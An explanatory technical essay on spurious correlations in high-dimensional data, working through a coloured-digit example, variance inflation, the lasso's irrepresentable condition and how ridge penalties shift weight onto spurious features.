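# Correlated features in high-dimensional data and the choice of which information a model should use

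## What it means to choose between correlated features

Correlated features are properties of data that tend to rise and fall together. A machine learning model (a program that learns from examples to predict an answer) can often reach the same answer from either of two such features. Choosing between them is difficult because the examples may contain little evidence about which will still work later. For example, most boats in a collection of photographs float on blue water, so a model can recognise them by their shape or by the blue around them. Both methods work on the collection, but the model needs to use shape to recognise a boat in a repair shed.

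Whoever builds or uses the model therefore has to decide which information it should use, and then check whether it uses that information. If nobody decides, training determines what the model uses, which is often the background.

### The coloured digits

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) begins with the boat example and then turns to a case simple enough to work through by hand. The images show handwritten zeros and ones, and most zeros are blue while most ones are red. The model must identify the digit regardless of its colour.

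The answer to predict, zero or one, is the label. A feature is any property of the input that could help to predict it, so shape and colour both qualify. In a real image neither is a single number. An image of this kind consists of about 2,000 numbers (a grid of pixels with three colour channels), which is what makes the data high-dimensional, and shape and colour are both patterns across many of them. For the arithmetic, Bombari and Mondelli shrink each image to two numbers: x is +1 for a one and −1 for a zero, and y is +1 for red and −1 for blue. Suppose the training data are 1,000 images with these counts:

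| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 475 | 25 |
| One | 25 | 475 |

The linear correlation ρ between two features measures how closely they follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1. When both features take the values +1 and −1 equally often, ρ is the share of images in which they agree minus the share in which they disagree, here 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The covariance matrix has each feature's variance (its average squared distance from its mean) on the diagonal and the covariances between pairs of features everywhere else. The matrix for the two-number digits has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), while the matrix for the full images has about 2,000 rows.

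The variation in colour that shape does not explain matters more than the correlation itself. The best linear guess at an image's colour from its shape is 0.9x. This guess is off by 0.1 on the 950 images in which colour and digit agree (the majority group) and by 1.9 on the 50 in which they disagree (the minority group), so the average squared error is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 3.61 = 0.19. This equals 1 − ρ², the unexplained share of the colour's variance, which recurs throughout the theory of correlated features. The minority group contributes 0.18 of the 0.19. If ρ were 1, there would be no minority group and no unexplained variance, and a model that uses colour would be indistinguishable on these data from one that uses shape.

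### What training and testing reward

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs) to minimise the average loss, a measure of error, on the training data. That objective contains no preference for shape over colour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, traces part of the problem to this lack of guidance: a model learning to tell waterbirds from landbirds gets images and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

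With clean handwriting, a model that uses shape would score 100% on the thousand digits and the rule "red means one" only 95%, so shape is the better predictor. But if the handwriting is so bad that even the best model using only shape is right for 93% of the images, colour becomes the better single predictor, and minimising average loss favours using it.

Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights during training. The most common version, ridge regression, penalises the sum of their squares. If colour and shape agreed in every image, a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on colour would predict exactly as well as a weight of ½ on each. The sum of squares is 1 for the first pair and ½ for the second, so the penalty favours sharing the weight between shape and colour. An over-parameterised model has more adjustable weights than training examples. A model with one weight for each of 2,000 input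 numbers is over-parameterised when trained on 1,000 images, but not when trained on the 60,000 in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits from which the coloured ones derive. In an over-parameterised model, many settings of the weights can fit the training data perfectly, so the training procedure determines which one the model uses.

Testing a model on held-out images from the same source may not reveal which feature it uses. These images are in-distribution, meaning that the process that produced the training data also produced them, including their colours, so the rule "red means one" scores about 95% on them too. Out-of-distribution data come from a different process. If a coin toss decides each colour, the colour rule's score falls to 50%, while the score of a model that uses shape stays the same. Bombari and Mondelli make the photographic equivalent by putting a truck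 in front of the boat's blue background.

Cross-validation repeatedly splits one dataset into a training part and a held-out part, so every test is in-distribution. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023) concludes that cross-validation cannot reveal this lack of robustness. Luis Moneda (2021), in *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality*, criticizes pooling all the data and shuffling it before the split for the same reason. As long as the boats in the test set also sit on blue water, the blue is useful information, and a model that ignores it may well score lower than one that uses it.

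### Core features need not be causes

A core feature is one whose relation to the label should hold wherever people use the model. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change or vanish when people use the model. A shortcut is a spurious feature that a model relies on. A causal feature causes the label.

Some evidence supports treating core features and causal features as the same thing. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* divides the features associated with a label into its causes, its effects and other effects of its causes, and argues that a model built on the direct causes will be more robust. A simulated case study in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) also supports this. Its models predict lung cancer either from smoking, diet and lung volume or from smoking and diet alone. Lung volume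 is a collider, a common effect of other variables. The models with all three features did slightly better on a second observational study like the one that supplied the training data, but the models with only the two causes did better on a randomised trial, where the data arise differently.

However, the same rule discards the wrong feature when applied to the digits. A writer intends a zero and then draws its shape, so the label causes the shape. On this account, the shape is an effect, even though it is an excellent core feature. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, say that most machine-learning tasks likewise infer causes (labels) from effects (observations).

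Not everyone accepts that account of digits. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) lists three opinions: the image is an effect of the label, the image is its cause, or hidden variables produce both. Some evidence comes from semi-supervised learning, in which the model also gets images without labels. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) argues that these extra images could help if labels caused images, but should not help if images caused labels, because the statistics of images alone should then carry no information about how labels depend on them. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, a large number of experiments on image classification favour the label as the cause.

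Evidence from photographs of objects is similar but weaker. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) scored image features by whether they behaved like causes or effects of the label, and by how strongly they belonged to the object. Among the top 1% of features on each causal score, the effect-like features belonged more to the object than the cause-like ones did in all 20 object classes, which would happen by chance about once in a million times. Among the top 20%, the pattern held in 16 of the 20 classes. There was no consistent pattern for the surroundings, so the direction of causation alone cannot identify a background feature such as the blue water. The disagreement about digits also does not change which features a digit classifier should use.

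A causal feature can also fail to be core, because its effect can change. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) uses domain knowledge to sort the twelve features in 17,379 records from a bicycle-hire scheme. Eight have a direct physical or behavioural mechanism, including temperature, humidity, the hour and whether it is a working day. The other four (season, month, weekday and year) are stand-ins or trends. Working days cause hires because people cycle to work. If half the employers in the city let their staff work from home, working days would still cause hires, but the effect would be different, and a model that had learned the old effect would be wrong even if it used no stand-ins. Moneda also grants that causal relations in social settings drift and are far less constant than people expect physical laws to be.

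The month, by contrast, causes nothing, but it tracks the temperature in a given city year after year, so an operator who uses the model only in that city loses little by relying on it. If a model trained in the Northern Hemisphere were used in the Southern Hemisphere, it would predict summer temperatures in July, which is winter there.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

The word "spurious" is older than machine learning and has never had one meaning. In the 1890s, Karl Pearson called a correlation spurious when there was no causation behind it. Udny Yule, writing in 1926, meant chance correlations between two time series that would disappear in a longer record. Moneda gives an example that Yule's meaning does not cover. In Brazilian football news, a player's name predicts which club an article is about because he plays for that club, but only until he transfers.

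Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, studied what machine-learning researchers mean by "spurious" in practice. In the enlarged 2026 version of their survey, they coded 287 papers by the reason each gave for objecting to a correlation. Some papers gave several reasons and count more than once.

| Reason | The model should use only correlations that … | Papers |
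|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | do no harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |
| Causation | reflect cause and effect | 12 (4%) |

So the textbook meaning is the rarest. The counts come from hand-coding published papers and show how authors justify their work in print, so the gap between 12 percent and the rest matters more than the exact percentages.

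All these meanings agree in the boat example, which is probably why it is so popular, but in other cases they conflict. Bright nights coincide with large tides because the moon drives both, so the correlation is spurious in Pearson's sense, but it is stable and predicts tides fairly well. Online abuse disproportionately targets minority groups, so mentions of these groups predict abuse, including in new data. But a filter that uses this correlation will also penalise harmless posts that contain the word "gay". Someone concerned about harm would therefore drop the feature, even though it would be worth keeping for generalisation.

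Relevance also depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally defines a correlation as spurious if it is between the label and an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task as intended, so someone must first state the task and its relevant features. If the task is to classify habitats, the water behind the bird becomes the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The definition does not depend on the strength of the correlation, so even a feature that always predicts the label correctly can be spurious.

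Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and lies "in the eye of the beholder". The first claim seems right, but the second seems a little too strong. Suppose two offices hold identical sets of a thousand coloured digits. In one, clerks follow a rule to write zeros in blue and ones in red, with a mistake one time in twenty, and the same rule will apply to whoever writes the digits that the model reads later. In the other, the colours depended on which pens happened to be on which desk that week. Colour is a usable feature in the first office and a spurious one in the second, though no analysis of the images could tell the offices apart. The difference is still a matter of fact, and a person can be wrong about it. The data don't determine where the model will be used or for what purpose. No correlation survives every conceivable change, yet Bell and Wang also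 found that researchers who appeal to generalisability rarely say which new data they mean.

### The questions in order

For someone who has to make the decision, the problem breaks down into six questions.

1. Can the data separate the features? Fifty odd-coloured digits in a thousand give something to work with. With none, no method can do it from these images alone. It also matters whether the correlation comes from the world, from the way somebody collected the data, or from chance.
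2. What will training choose if nobody intervenes? The penalty on the weights, the size of the model and the ease of reading each feature all have a say in this.
3. Should the model use the feature at all? In the office with the pen rule, a ban on colour would throw away accuracy for nothing.
4. What further evidence would separate the candidates? A batch from an office with other pens might, or a few hundred red zeros that somebody makes on purpose.
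5. How does one remove a feature? Turning the images grey looks like an easy answer for the digits, except that red and blue usually come out as different greys. The water behind a boat is harder still.
6. How does one test the result? Overall accuracy on more images of the same kind will not do. The colour rule gets 95% there and none of the 50 odd digits right, which is why many tests report accuracy on the worst group.

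## Checking whether the data can tell the features apart

Of the thousand coloured digits, 50 have the wrong colour for their shape. Whether 50 is enough to tell the two features apart depends on how precisely the images determine the weight a model should put on each feature. For linear models, an exact formula gives this precision.

### How precisely the data determine a weight

Suppose a person gives each image a rating g for how much it looks like a one. A linear model predicts the rating as ax + by, where x is the shape, y is the colour, and a and b are their weights. The rest of the rating is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Ordinary linear regression, which has no penalty on the weights, chooses the a and b with the smallest squared error. A second set of ratings would contain different noise and give slightly different weights. The variance of b across repeated sets of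 ratings shows how well the data determine the weight on colour.

On the 950 images in which shape and colour agree, y equals x and the model predicts (a + b)x, so these images determine only a + b, and the estimate has a variance of σ²/950. On the other 50 images, y equals −x and the model predicts (a − b)x, so they determine only a − b, with a variance of σ²/50. Subtracting a − b from a + b gives 2b, so the variance of the estimate of b is (σ²/950 + σ²/50)/4 = σ²/190. If shape and colour were uncorrelated, they would agree in 500 images and disagree in 500, and the variance would be σ²/1,000. The correlation therefore makes the variance 5.3 times as large.

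Nearly all of that variance is due to having so few odd images. Doubling the 950 ordinary images would reduce it by 2.5%, while doubling the 50 odd ones would reduce it by 47.5%. Ordinary images alone, however many there are, can't show how to divide the weight between shape and colour.

The same reasoning works for any number of features. First, predict colour from all the other features by linear regression, and let r be the part of colour that this prediction misses. If the other features explain a share R² of colour's variance, and that variance is 1, then the squares of r over n examples add up to n(1 − R²). The remainder r has no correlation with the other features in these examples, so multiplying each rating by r and summing removes their contribution. What remains is b times the sum of r², plus noise. Dividing by the sum of r² gives the regression weight on colour, and the noise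 in it has a variance of σ² divided by the same sum:

Variance of b = σ² / (n(1 − R²))

For the digits, r is y − 0.9x, and its squared values add up to 1,000 × 0.19 = 190, as before. *Diagnosing Collinearity* gives the same formula for features on any scale and calls the factor 1/(1 − R²) the variance inflation factor. With two features, R² is ρ², so the factor is one divided by the unexplained share, 1 − ρ².

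| Correlation ρ | Unexplained share 1 − ρ² | Variance inflation | Images that match 1,000 uncorrelated ones | Images among these in which the features disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 1,333 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 5,263 | 263 |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 10.3 | 10,256 | 256 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 50.3 | 50,251 | 251 |
| 1 | 0 | unbounded | no number is enough | 0 |

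As the correlation increases, the total number of images needed rises steeply, but the number of disagreements needed levels off at about 250. For two features that take the values +1 and −1, counting the disagreements is therefore almost as informative as computing the formula.

A common rule is that an inflation factor above 10 is serious. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 17* (2015) describes this as folklore whose origin and justification its author could not find. The rule also uses the same threshold for every sample size, even though a factor of 50 is harmless with ten million images and a factor of 5 can make the estimates useless with forty.

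A model can also predict very well even when its individual weights are uncertain. Its predictions for images with the usual colours depend only on a + b, which the 950 ordinary images determine accurately. Its predictions for the odd images depend on a − b, and the estimate of a − b has 19 times the variance of the estimate of a + b.

### Dependence that pairwise correlations miss

Looking for large correlations between pairs of features, a natural shortcut when there are thousands, can miss a feature that many others jointly determine.

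A dataset could have 100 independent features, each with variance 1, and another feature equal to their sum divided by 10. This new feature also has variance 1, and its correlation with each of the others is only 0.1. No pair looks worrying, because each of the 100 explains only 1% of the new feature's variance. Together they explain all of it, so R² is 1 and the inflation is unbounded. The Carnegie Mellon University lecture gives a smaller version, in which a third feature is the average of two independent ones. In a simulation with 100 examples, its correlations with the other two are 0.73 and 0.72, which would not alarm most people.

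Images can easily contain this kind of dependence. A faint blue tint over the whole picture may be only weakly related to each pixel, even though the pixels together determine it exactly.

One way to find such dependence is to regress each feature on all the others and check R². Another is to compute the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the data along a set of perpendicular directions. For the coloured digits, the variance is 1.9 along the direction in which shape and colour increase together and 0.1 along the direction in which one increases as the other decreases. An eigenvalue of zero means that some weighted sum of the features never varies, and the corresponding direction shows which features are in that sum.

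Often the question concerns two groups of features, for example all the numbers that describe the object and all those that describe the background. The Schur complement then takes the place of 1 − ρ². Write Σxx for the covariance matrix of the core features, Σyy for that of the spurious features, and Σxy and Σyx for the covariances between the two groups. The Schur complement is

S = Σyy − Σyx Σxx⁻¹ Σxy

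The second term is the part of the spurious features' covariance explained by the best linear prediction from the core features, so S is the covariance that remains. With one core and one spurious feature, each of variance 1, S equals 1 − ρ². If the core features are the 100 independent features and the spurious feature is their scaled sum, S equals 1 − 100 × 0.1² = 0, which shows the dependence that was not visible in the pairwise correlations.

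When there are several spurious features, S is a matrix, and Bombari and Mondelli use its smallest eigenvalue to measure how strongly the two groups are correlated. Suppose the digits vary in colour, which has a correlation of 0.9 with shape, and in paper brightness, which is correlated with neither. S then has 0.19 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The smallest eigenvalue, 0.19, shows the strong correlation between colour and shape, which the average of 0.595 would obscure.

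All of these checks are linear. If x is distributed symmetrically around zero and y is x², their correlation is zero, although x determines y. A linear model could separate them, but a neural network could compute x² from x and would then have two sources for the same information.

### Chance correlations and too few examples

High dimension also creates correlations that do not exist outside the sample. Suppose a laboratory measures 10,000 genes in 100 patients, and none of the genes is related to the disease. In this sample, the correlation between any one gene and the disease will typically be within about 1/√100 = 0.1 of zero, but the largest of the 10,000 correlations will be much further from zero.

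The chance that a bell-shaped quantity lies more than t standard deviations from its mean falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among d irrelevant features, the largest correlation should therefore lie about t = √(2 ln d) standard deviations from zero, where d × e^(−t²/2) equals 1. The standard deviation is 1/√n, so the largest correlation is about √(2 ln d / n), which is 0.43 for this laboratory. This estimate is slightly high. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution of a single chance correlation, which implies a typical maximum of about 0.39. If only one gene were tested, a correlation this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 attempts.

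The estimate depends on the number of features only through its logarithm. Having a million irrelevant genes would raise it from 0.43 to 0.53, while having 10,000 patients instead of 100 would reduce it from 0.43 to 0.04. But if the number of patients is fixed, the largest correlation can approach 1 as the number of features grows without limit.

The problem is worse when features are combined. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) simulates the best match that any four irrelevant features can achieve together, which is at least as strong as the best single match. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives how well the best combination of a given number of features would match the label if none were related to it, which gives researchers a benchmark to test their own result against. One of its examples is predicting the activity of a single gene, CHRNA6, from many other gene measurements.

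An ordinary held-out test can catch a correlation that arose by chance, provided that nobody used the held-out examples to choose the feature. In a hundred new patients from the same hospital, the correlation between the chosen gene and the disease would probably be only about 0.1 or less. The test would not catch the correlation between boats and blue water, because a hundred new photographs from the same collection would still show boats on blue water.

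When there are fewer examples than features, the data cannot determine the weights. With one image in which x and y are both 1 and the rating is 1, any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. With 1,000 images of 2,000 numbers each, there are at least 1,000 independent ways to change the weights without changing any prediction on the training images. Regressing one of these numbers on the other 1,999 will generally give an R² of 1, even if the numbers are unrelated outside the sample. An R² of 1 from a sample this small therefore does not show that the features always go together.

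### When automatic selection picks the wrong feature

A method for selecting features may fail to separate them even when the data can. The lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This tends to set many weights to exactly zero, so people use the lasso to choose features. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) worked out when it chooses the right ones, given enough data.

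They call their answer the irrepresentable condition. Suppose the label truly depends on some of the features (the relevant ones) and not on the others. Predict an irrelevant feature from the relevant ones by linear regression, and add up the regression coefficients, reversing the sign of each coefficient whose relevant feature has a negative true weight. The total must lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant feature. In symbols, C₁₁ is the covariance matrix of the relevant features, C₂₁ contains the covariances between the irrelevant and the relevant ones, and β₁ is the list of true weights. The condition is

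|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

for every entry. This version is necessary for the lasso to recover the right features and the right signs. A slightly stricter version, which keeps every entry below 1 by a fixed margin, is sufficient.

Zhao and Yu illustrate this with two independent features, x₁ and x₂, and an irrelevant third:

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

Here e is independent noise, and all the variances are 1. If the true weights on x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 3, the total is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, so the condition fails. In their simulation with 1,000 examples, the lasso selected x₃ first and never set its weight back to zero. If the true weights are −2 and 3, the total is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0, so the lasso can drop x₃.

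The penalty causes the failure. A weight of w on x₃ can replace a weight of ⅔w on each of x₁ and x₂, which reduces the sum of absolute weights by w/3. The noise in x₃ adds an error of w²/9. For a small enough w, the penalty falls by more than the error rises, however weak the penalty is. More data does not help, because the swap would lower the sum of error and penalty even if the lasso used the exact covariances.

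The data can tell the features apart here. The two relevant features leave 1/9 of the variance of x₃ unexplained, so the variance inflation factor is 9, and with 1,000 examples ordinary regression estimates the weight on x₃ with a standard error of about 0.095σ. Zhao and Yu point out that dropping small weights after ordinary regression selects the right features as the sample grows, if there are more examples than features. If the lasso keeps a feature, it therefore doesn't follow that the label depends on it.

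To get a sense of how demanding the condition is, Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random covariance matrices for each of several sizes.

| Number of features | Condition holds when 1 in 8 features is relevant | Condition holds when half are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 33.8% |
| 16 | 93.7% | 8.9% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 1.3% |
| 64 | 68.6% | 0% |
| 128 | 43.0% | 0% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% |

Real data do not come from random matrices, so these percentages are only a rough guide. Some correlation structures satisfy the condition at any size. With a single relevant feature, the condition holds as long as no correlation reaches 1, so for the two-number digits the lasso would eventually select shape over colour if only shape mattered. With q relevant features, the condition holds if every correlation stays below 1/(2q − 1) by a fixed margin. This limit is a third for two relevant features and a ninth for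 five.

### What more data of the same kind can settle

Whether a larger sample would help depends on what the spurious feature adds once the model has the core feature. The spurious feature may add no information, it may add some, or the two features may be impossible to tell apart.

Suppose first that the rating depends only on shape, so that g is x plus noise. Colour has a correlation of 0.9 with shape, so it also predicts the rating, but this correlation is redundant because colour adds nothing once the shape is known. The best weights are 1 on shape and 0 on colour, and ordinary regression finds them on average. Bombari and Mondelli prove the corresponding result for many features. They use inputs like the truck in front of the boat's blue background to measure how far a trained model's output still follows the original label. For regression without a penalty on large weights, this measure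 averages zero over the noise in the labels. A single sample will still give colour some weight by chance, but ten times as many images would reduce the variance of that weight from σ²/190 to σ²/1,900. Adding a penalty changes this result even for redundant correlations.

Now suppose that the handwriting is poor. The true shape x is still the thing to predict, but the model sees only a blurred measurement of it, s, which equals x plus noise with variance v. Colour still has a correlation of 0.9 with the true shape, and the blur has nothing to do with colour. Colour now helps the model to guess what the blur has hidden, so the correlation is informative. With unlimited data, the best linear weights are

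- 0.19 / (0.19 + v) on the measured shape
- 0.9v / (0.19 + v) on the colour

The 0.19 is 1 − ρ² again, and the weights depend on how large the blur v is relative to it. If v is 0.01, the model uses mostly shape, with weights of 0.95 on shape and 0.045 on colour. If v is 0.19, the weights are 0.5 and 0.45. More images of the same kind would only make the estimates of these weights more precise. With v at 0.19, using colour as well as shape lowers the average squared error from 0.16 to 0.095, as long as colour and shape remain correlated in the same way. If a coin toss then decides the colours, the error of the model that uses both features rises to 0.50, while the error of a model that uses only shape stays at 0.16.

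A spurious feature can also be informative when the model measures the core feature perfectly, if the label causes the spurious feature. Doctors insert a chest drain because they have diagnosed a collapsed lung, so a drain in an X-ray is evidence for the diagnosis beyond what the lung shows. Suppose the label g is x + u, where x is the core feature and u is variation that x does not capture, and the spurious feature y is g plus noise. Then y − x equals u plus that noise. If u and the noise have the same variance, the best guess for u is half of y − x. The best prediction of g is therefore ½x + ½y, so the spurious feature gets half the weight even with unlimited data.

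A developer can distinguish a redundant correlation from an informative one by tracking the weight on the suspect feature as the sample grows. If the weight shrinks towards zero along with its standard error, the feature was probably redundant. If it settles at 0.45, the feature adds information. That alone does not make it a core feature, because a useful second measurement of the shape could produce the same weight.

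If colour and shape agree in every image, they are perfectly correlated, and every way of dividing the weight between them predicts equally well. Adding more images in which they agree does not help. The choice has to be based on something else, such as outside knowledge, images in which colour and shape disagree, or a preference in the training procedure.

### Varying the correlation and the length of training

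An experiment in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, September 2026) shows that perfect correlation differs sharply from nearly perfect correlation. The experiment used models that generate sound for video. These models should work out the sound from the event, such as a cup hitting the floor, but they may rely on how the material looks instead.

Xu and colleagues built artificial data in which they knew the right answer. Each video was a list of 32 numbers that encoded one of eight events and one of eight appearances. The sound depended on the event and its distance, never on the appearance. They made the event signal weaker than the appearance signal, so that the appearance, which was the shortcut, was easier to read. During training, they forced the appearance to match the event with a probability that they varied, and otherwise chose it at random. They then tested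 the network on videos with random appearances. The table gives its average squared error on these videos for each probability of a forced match, after different lengths of training.

| Training steps | Probability 0.80 | Probability 0.90 | Probability 0.95 | Probability 0.99 | Probability 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
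| 6,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

At settings up to 0.95, the network soon learned to use the event, and longer training almost eliminated the extra error. At 0.99, the error after 400 steps was half as large as with perfect matching, but it fell to 0.0015 after 6,000 steps. Someone who stopped at 400 steps might have wrongly concluded that the data could not separate the two features. Each batch of 256 examples contained only about two mismatches on average at this setting, so those few examples were enough if training continued long enough. With perfect matching, longer training increased the error.

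The event determined the sound, and the network could identify the event from the video, so the imperfect correlations were close to redundant. An informative correlation would not have disappeared in the same way. The step counts also apply only to this small network and these data.

Perfect correlation does not force a model to use the shortcut either. In another test where appearance and event matched perfectly in training, Xu and colleagues made the event signal steadily stronger, and the error on videos with random appearances fell from 0.263 to 0.0027. The training data could not distinguish the two features at any signal strength, but the network used the event once it was easy enough to detect.

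### Whether larger and more varied training sets remove the confusion

Developers train the largest models on enormous fixed collections of text and images. Some AI safety researchers doubt that a large enough collection will contain examples that break every spurious correlation. Their argument concerns causes that the data do not record.

Suppose people who wear shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of dull ones, and a dataset records clothes and purchases but not the weather. In a town where 80% of the people in shorts are out in sunshine, 77% of the people in shorts buy ice cream. In a town where only 30% are out in sunshine, 44.5% do. A model trained on equal numbers of people in shorts from both towns will predict about 61% everywhere, which is wrong in both. More records would make the 61% estimate more precise, and records from a third town would only change the average,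 unless the model was given the town each record came from. The model would be even less useful for predicting how ice cream sales would change if a shopkeeper handed out shorts.

One objection is that a large neural network could infer features that were not recorded, such as the weather from sunscreen sales or the town from a street name, and adjust its predictions accordingly. Doubters reply that a model trained on a fixed dataset can infer a hidden cause but cannot confirm it without labels for the source of each record or experiments of its own. Even without that confirmation, inferring the weather can improve the model's predictions of purchases, but those predictions could get worse if its stand-in for the weather later stops tracking the weather.

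A second objection is that shortcuts cause more errors as the data grow. A rule that links shorts directly to ice cream is wrong about every runner who wears shorts in the cold, and a model fitting millions of such cases would do better to represent the sun. This is plausible when the data contain such cases, and the recovery at 0.99 in Xu and colleagues' experiment is consistent with it. The objection doesn't apply to data without them, because the shortcut then causes no errors that representing the sun would avoid.

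Language models may have another advantage, because their training text includes textbooks and reports of experiments. People also learn most of their science by reading, and few have tested for themselves whether smoking causes cancer. But a model can learn both the causal explanation and the spurious pattern, and use whichever better predicts the next words in a given context. A model that can explain that shorts do not cause ice-cream sales may therefore still use shorts to forecast those sales. Continued training after release has a similar weakness, since the new data may replace one spurious correlation with another.

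The experimental evidence suggests that enlarging the network does not stop it from relying on appearance, and that variety in the data helps only where it includes examples where appearance and event disagree. When each kind of event always had its own appearance in training, Xu and colleagues enlarged their network from 2,700 to 1.1 million weights, and the error with random appearances went from 0.173 to 0.184. When four of the eight kinds of event always had their own appearance and the other four had random ones, the network used the event correctly for the second group, with an error of 0.0012, but still relied on appearance for the first, with an error of 0.049.

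Earlier training on varied images did not stop the model from relying on colour in their test with real handwritten digits either. The model used ResNet-18, a network already trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and only its final part learned from images in which the colour always matched the digit. It identified every digit correctly when the colours still matched, but only 16% when the colours were random, compared with 10% for guessing.

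These networks are tiny by the standards of 2026, and a model with broad knowledge of the world might transfer what it learns from one case to another far better. But that improvement would come from outside knowledge, and a developer who relies on it would still have to test it on the particular pair of features. A billion varied photographs may include many boats in repair sheds, which help separate boats from water, but no red zeros, which would help separate digit from color.

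## How regularisation puts weight on a spurious feature

If a rating depends only on a digit's shape, and some digits have the wrong colour, ordinary regression gives colour a weight of zero on average. Ridge regression on the same data gives colour a positive weight, and collecting more images does not remove that weight if the penalty stays the same. Developers routinely add ridge penalties to make predictions less sensitive to noise, but these penalties can also make a model rely on a feature that can be ruled out from the data.

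### A measure of reliance

Bombari and Mondelli calculate the size of this effect. In their model, each input has a core part x and a spurious part y, both of which are lists of d numbers. The label is

g = x·θ + noise

where θ is the list of true weights, whose squares add up to 1, and the noise has variance σ². The spurious part does not appear in the equation. It predicts the label only because it is correlated with x.

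To measure how much a trained model f relies on y, they replace an input's core part with an independent one, x̃, like the truck in front of the boat's blue background, and leave y as it was. Their measure is the covariance between the model's new output and the original label g:

C = Cov(f(x̃, y), g)

Since x̃ is unrelated to g, any covariance must come through y. For a linear model, C is the sum over all spurious features of each feature's weight times its covariance with the label. If colour is the only spurious feature, with weight b and correlation ρ with shape, then C = ρb.

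Without a penalty, and with more examples than features, C averages zero because label noise is then the only source of error in the weights.

### Two weights under a penalty

Let τ be the strength of the ridge penalty, the number that multiplies the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that the data are unlimited and that shape and colour both have variance 1. The true weights are 1 on shape and 0 on colour. The ridge weights are

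- (1 + τ − ρ²) / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²) on shape
- τρ / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²) on colour

Multiplying the colour weight by ρ gives C = τρ² / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²). When ρ is 0.9 and τ is 0.1, the colour weight is 0.225, the other weight is 0.725, and C is about 0.20.

The colour weight appears because the penalty shrinks the weights more in some directions than in others. The true weights (1, 0) are the sum of (½, ½), which lies along the digits' high-variance direction (1.9), and (½, −½), which lies along their low-variance direction (0.1). Ridge regression multiplies each pair by its variance divided by the variance plus τ. With τ = 0.1, this factor is 0.95 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. The two colour weights, +½ and −½, cancel without the penalty, but ridge regression shrinks them to +0.475 and −0.25, which sum to 0.225.

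Without a penalty, the same weights would be best if both features carried extra independent noise of variance τ. As with the blurred handwriting, a penalty therefore makes the model use a redundant correlation as if it were informative.

| Penalty τ | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Colour weight ÷ shape weight | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
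| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

For a small penalty τ, C is roughly τρ²/(1 − ρ²), where ρ² is the explained share of colour's variance and 1 − ρ² is the unexplained share. That is 4.3τ at a correlation of 0.9 and 49τ at 0.99. C peaks when τ equals √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.44 at a correlation of 0.9.

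Beyond the peak, C falls because the penalty shrinks the model's whole output. But the ratio of the colour weight to the shape weight keeps rising towards ρ. A low C under a heavy penalty is therefore not evidence that the model has gone back to using shape.

### The effective penalty with limited data

The developer chooses a penalty λ, but with limited data the weights shrink as if the penalty were larger. The τ in the formulas is this effective penalty, and it satisfies

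1 − λ/τ = (1/n) × the sum of s/(s + τ) over all eigenvalues s of the covariance matrix

Each term in the sum is the factor by which the penalty shrinks one direction, so the sum roughly counts the directions that the model still uses. If that count is m, the effective penalty is τ = λ/(1 − m/n), which equals λ when data is unlimited. With 400 independent shape-and-colour pairs and 2,000 examples, an effective penalty of 0.1 gives m = 400 × (0.95 + 0.5) = 580 and λ = 0.071.

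For any covariance matrix Σ, Bombari and Mondelli's formula is

C = θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σθ

Here θ includes the zeros for the spurious features, and I is the identity matrix. The part before P is the list of ridge weights, P keeps only those on spurious features, and Σθ lists each feature's covariance with the label. The paper proves that, for Gaussian inputs, the C of a trained model converges to this value as the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. With independent pairs that all have the same correlation, the expression reduces to the formula for two weights.

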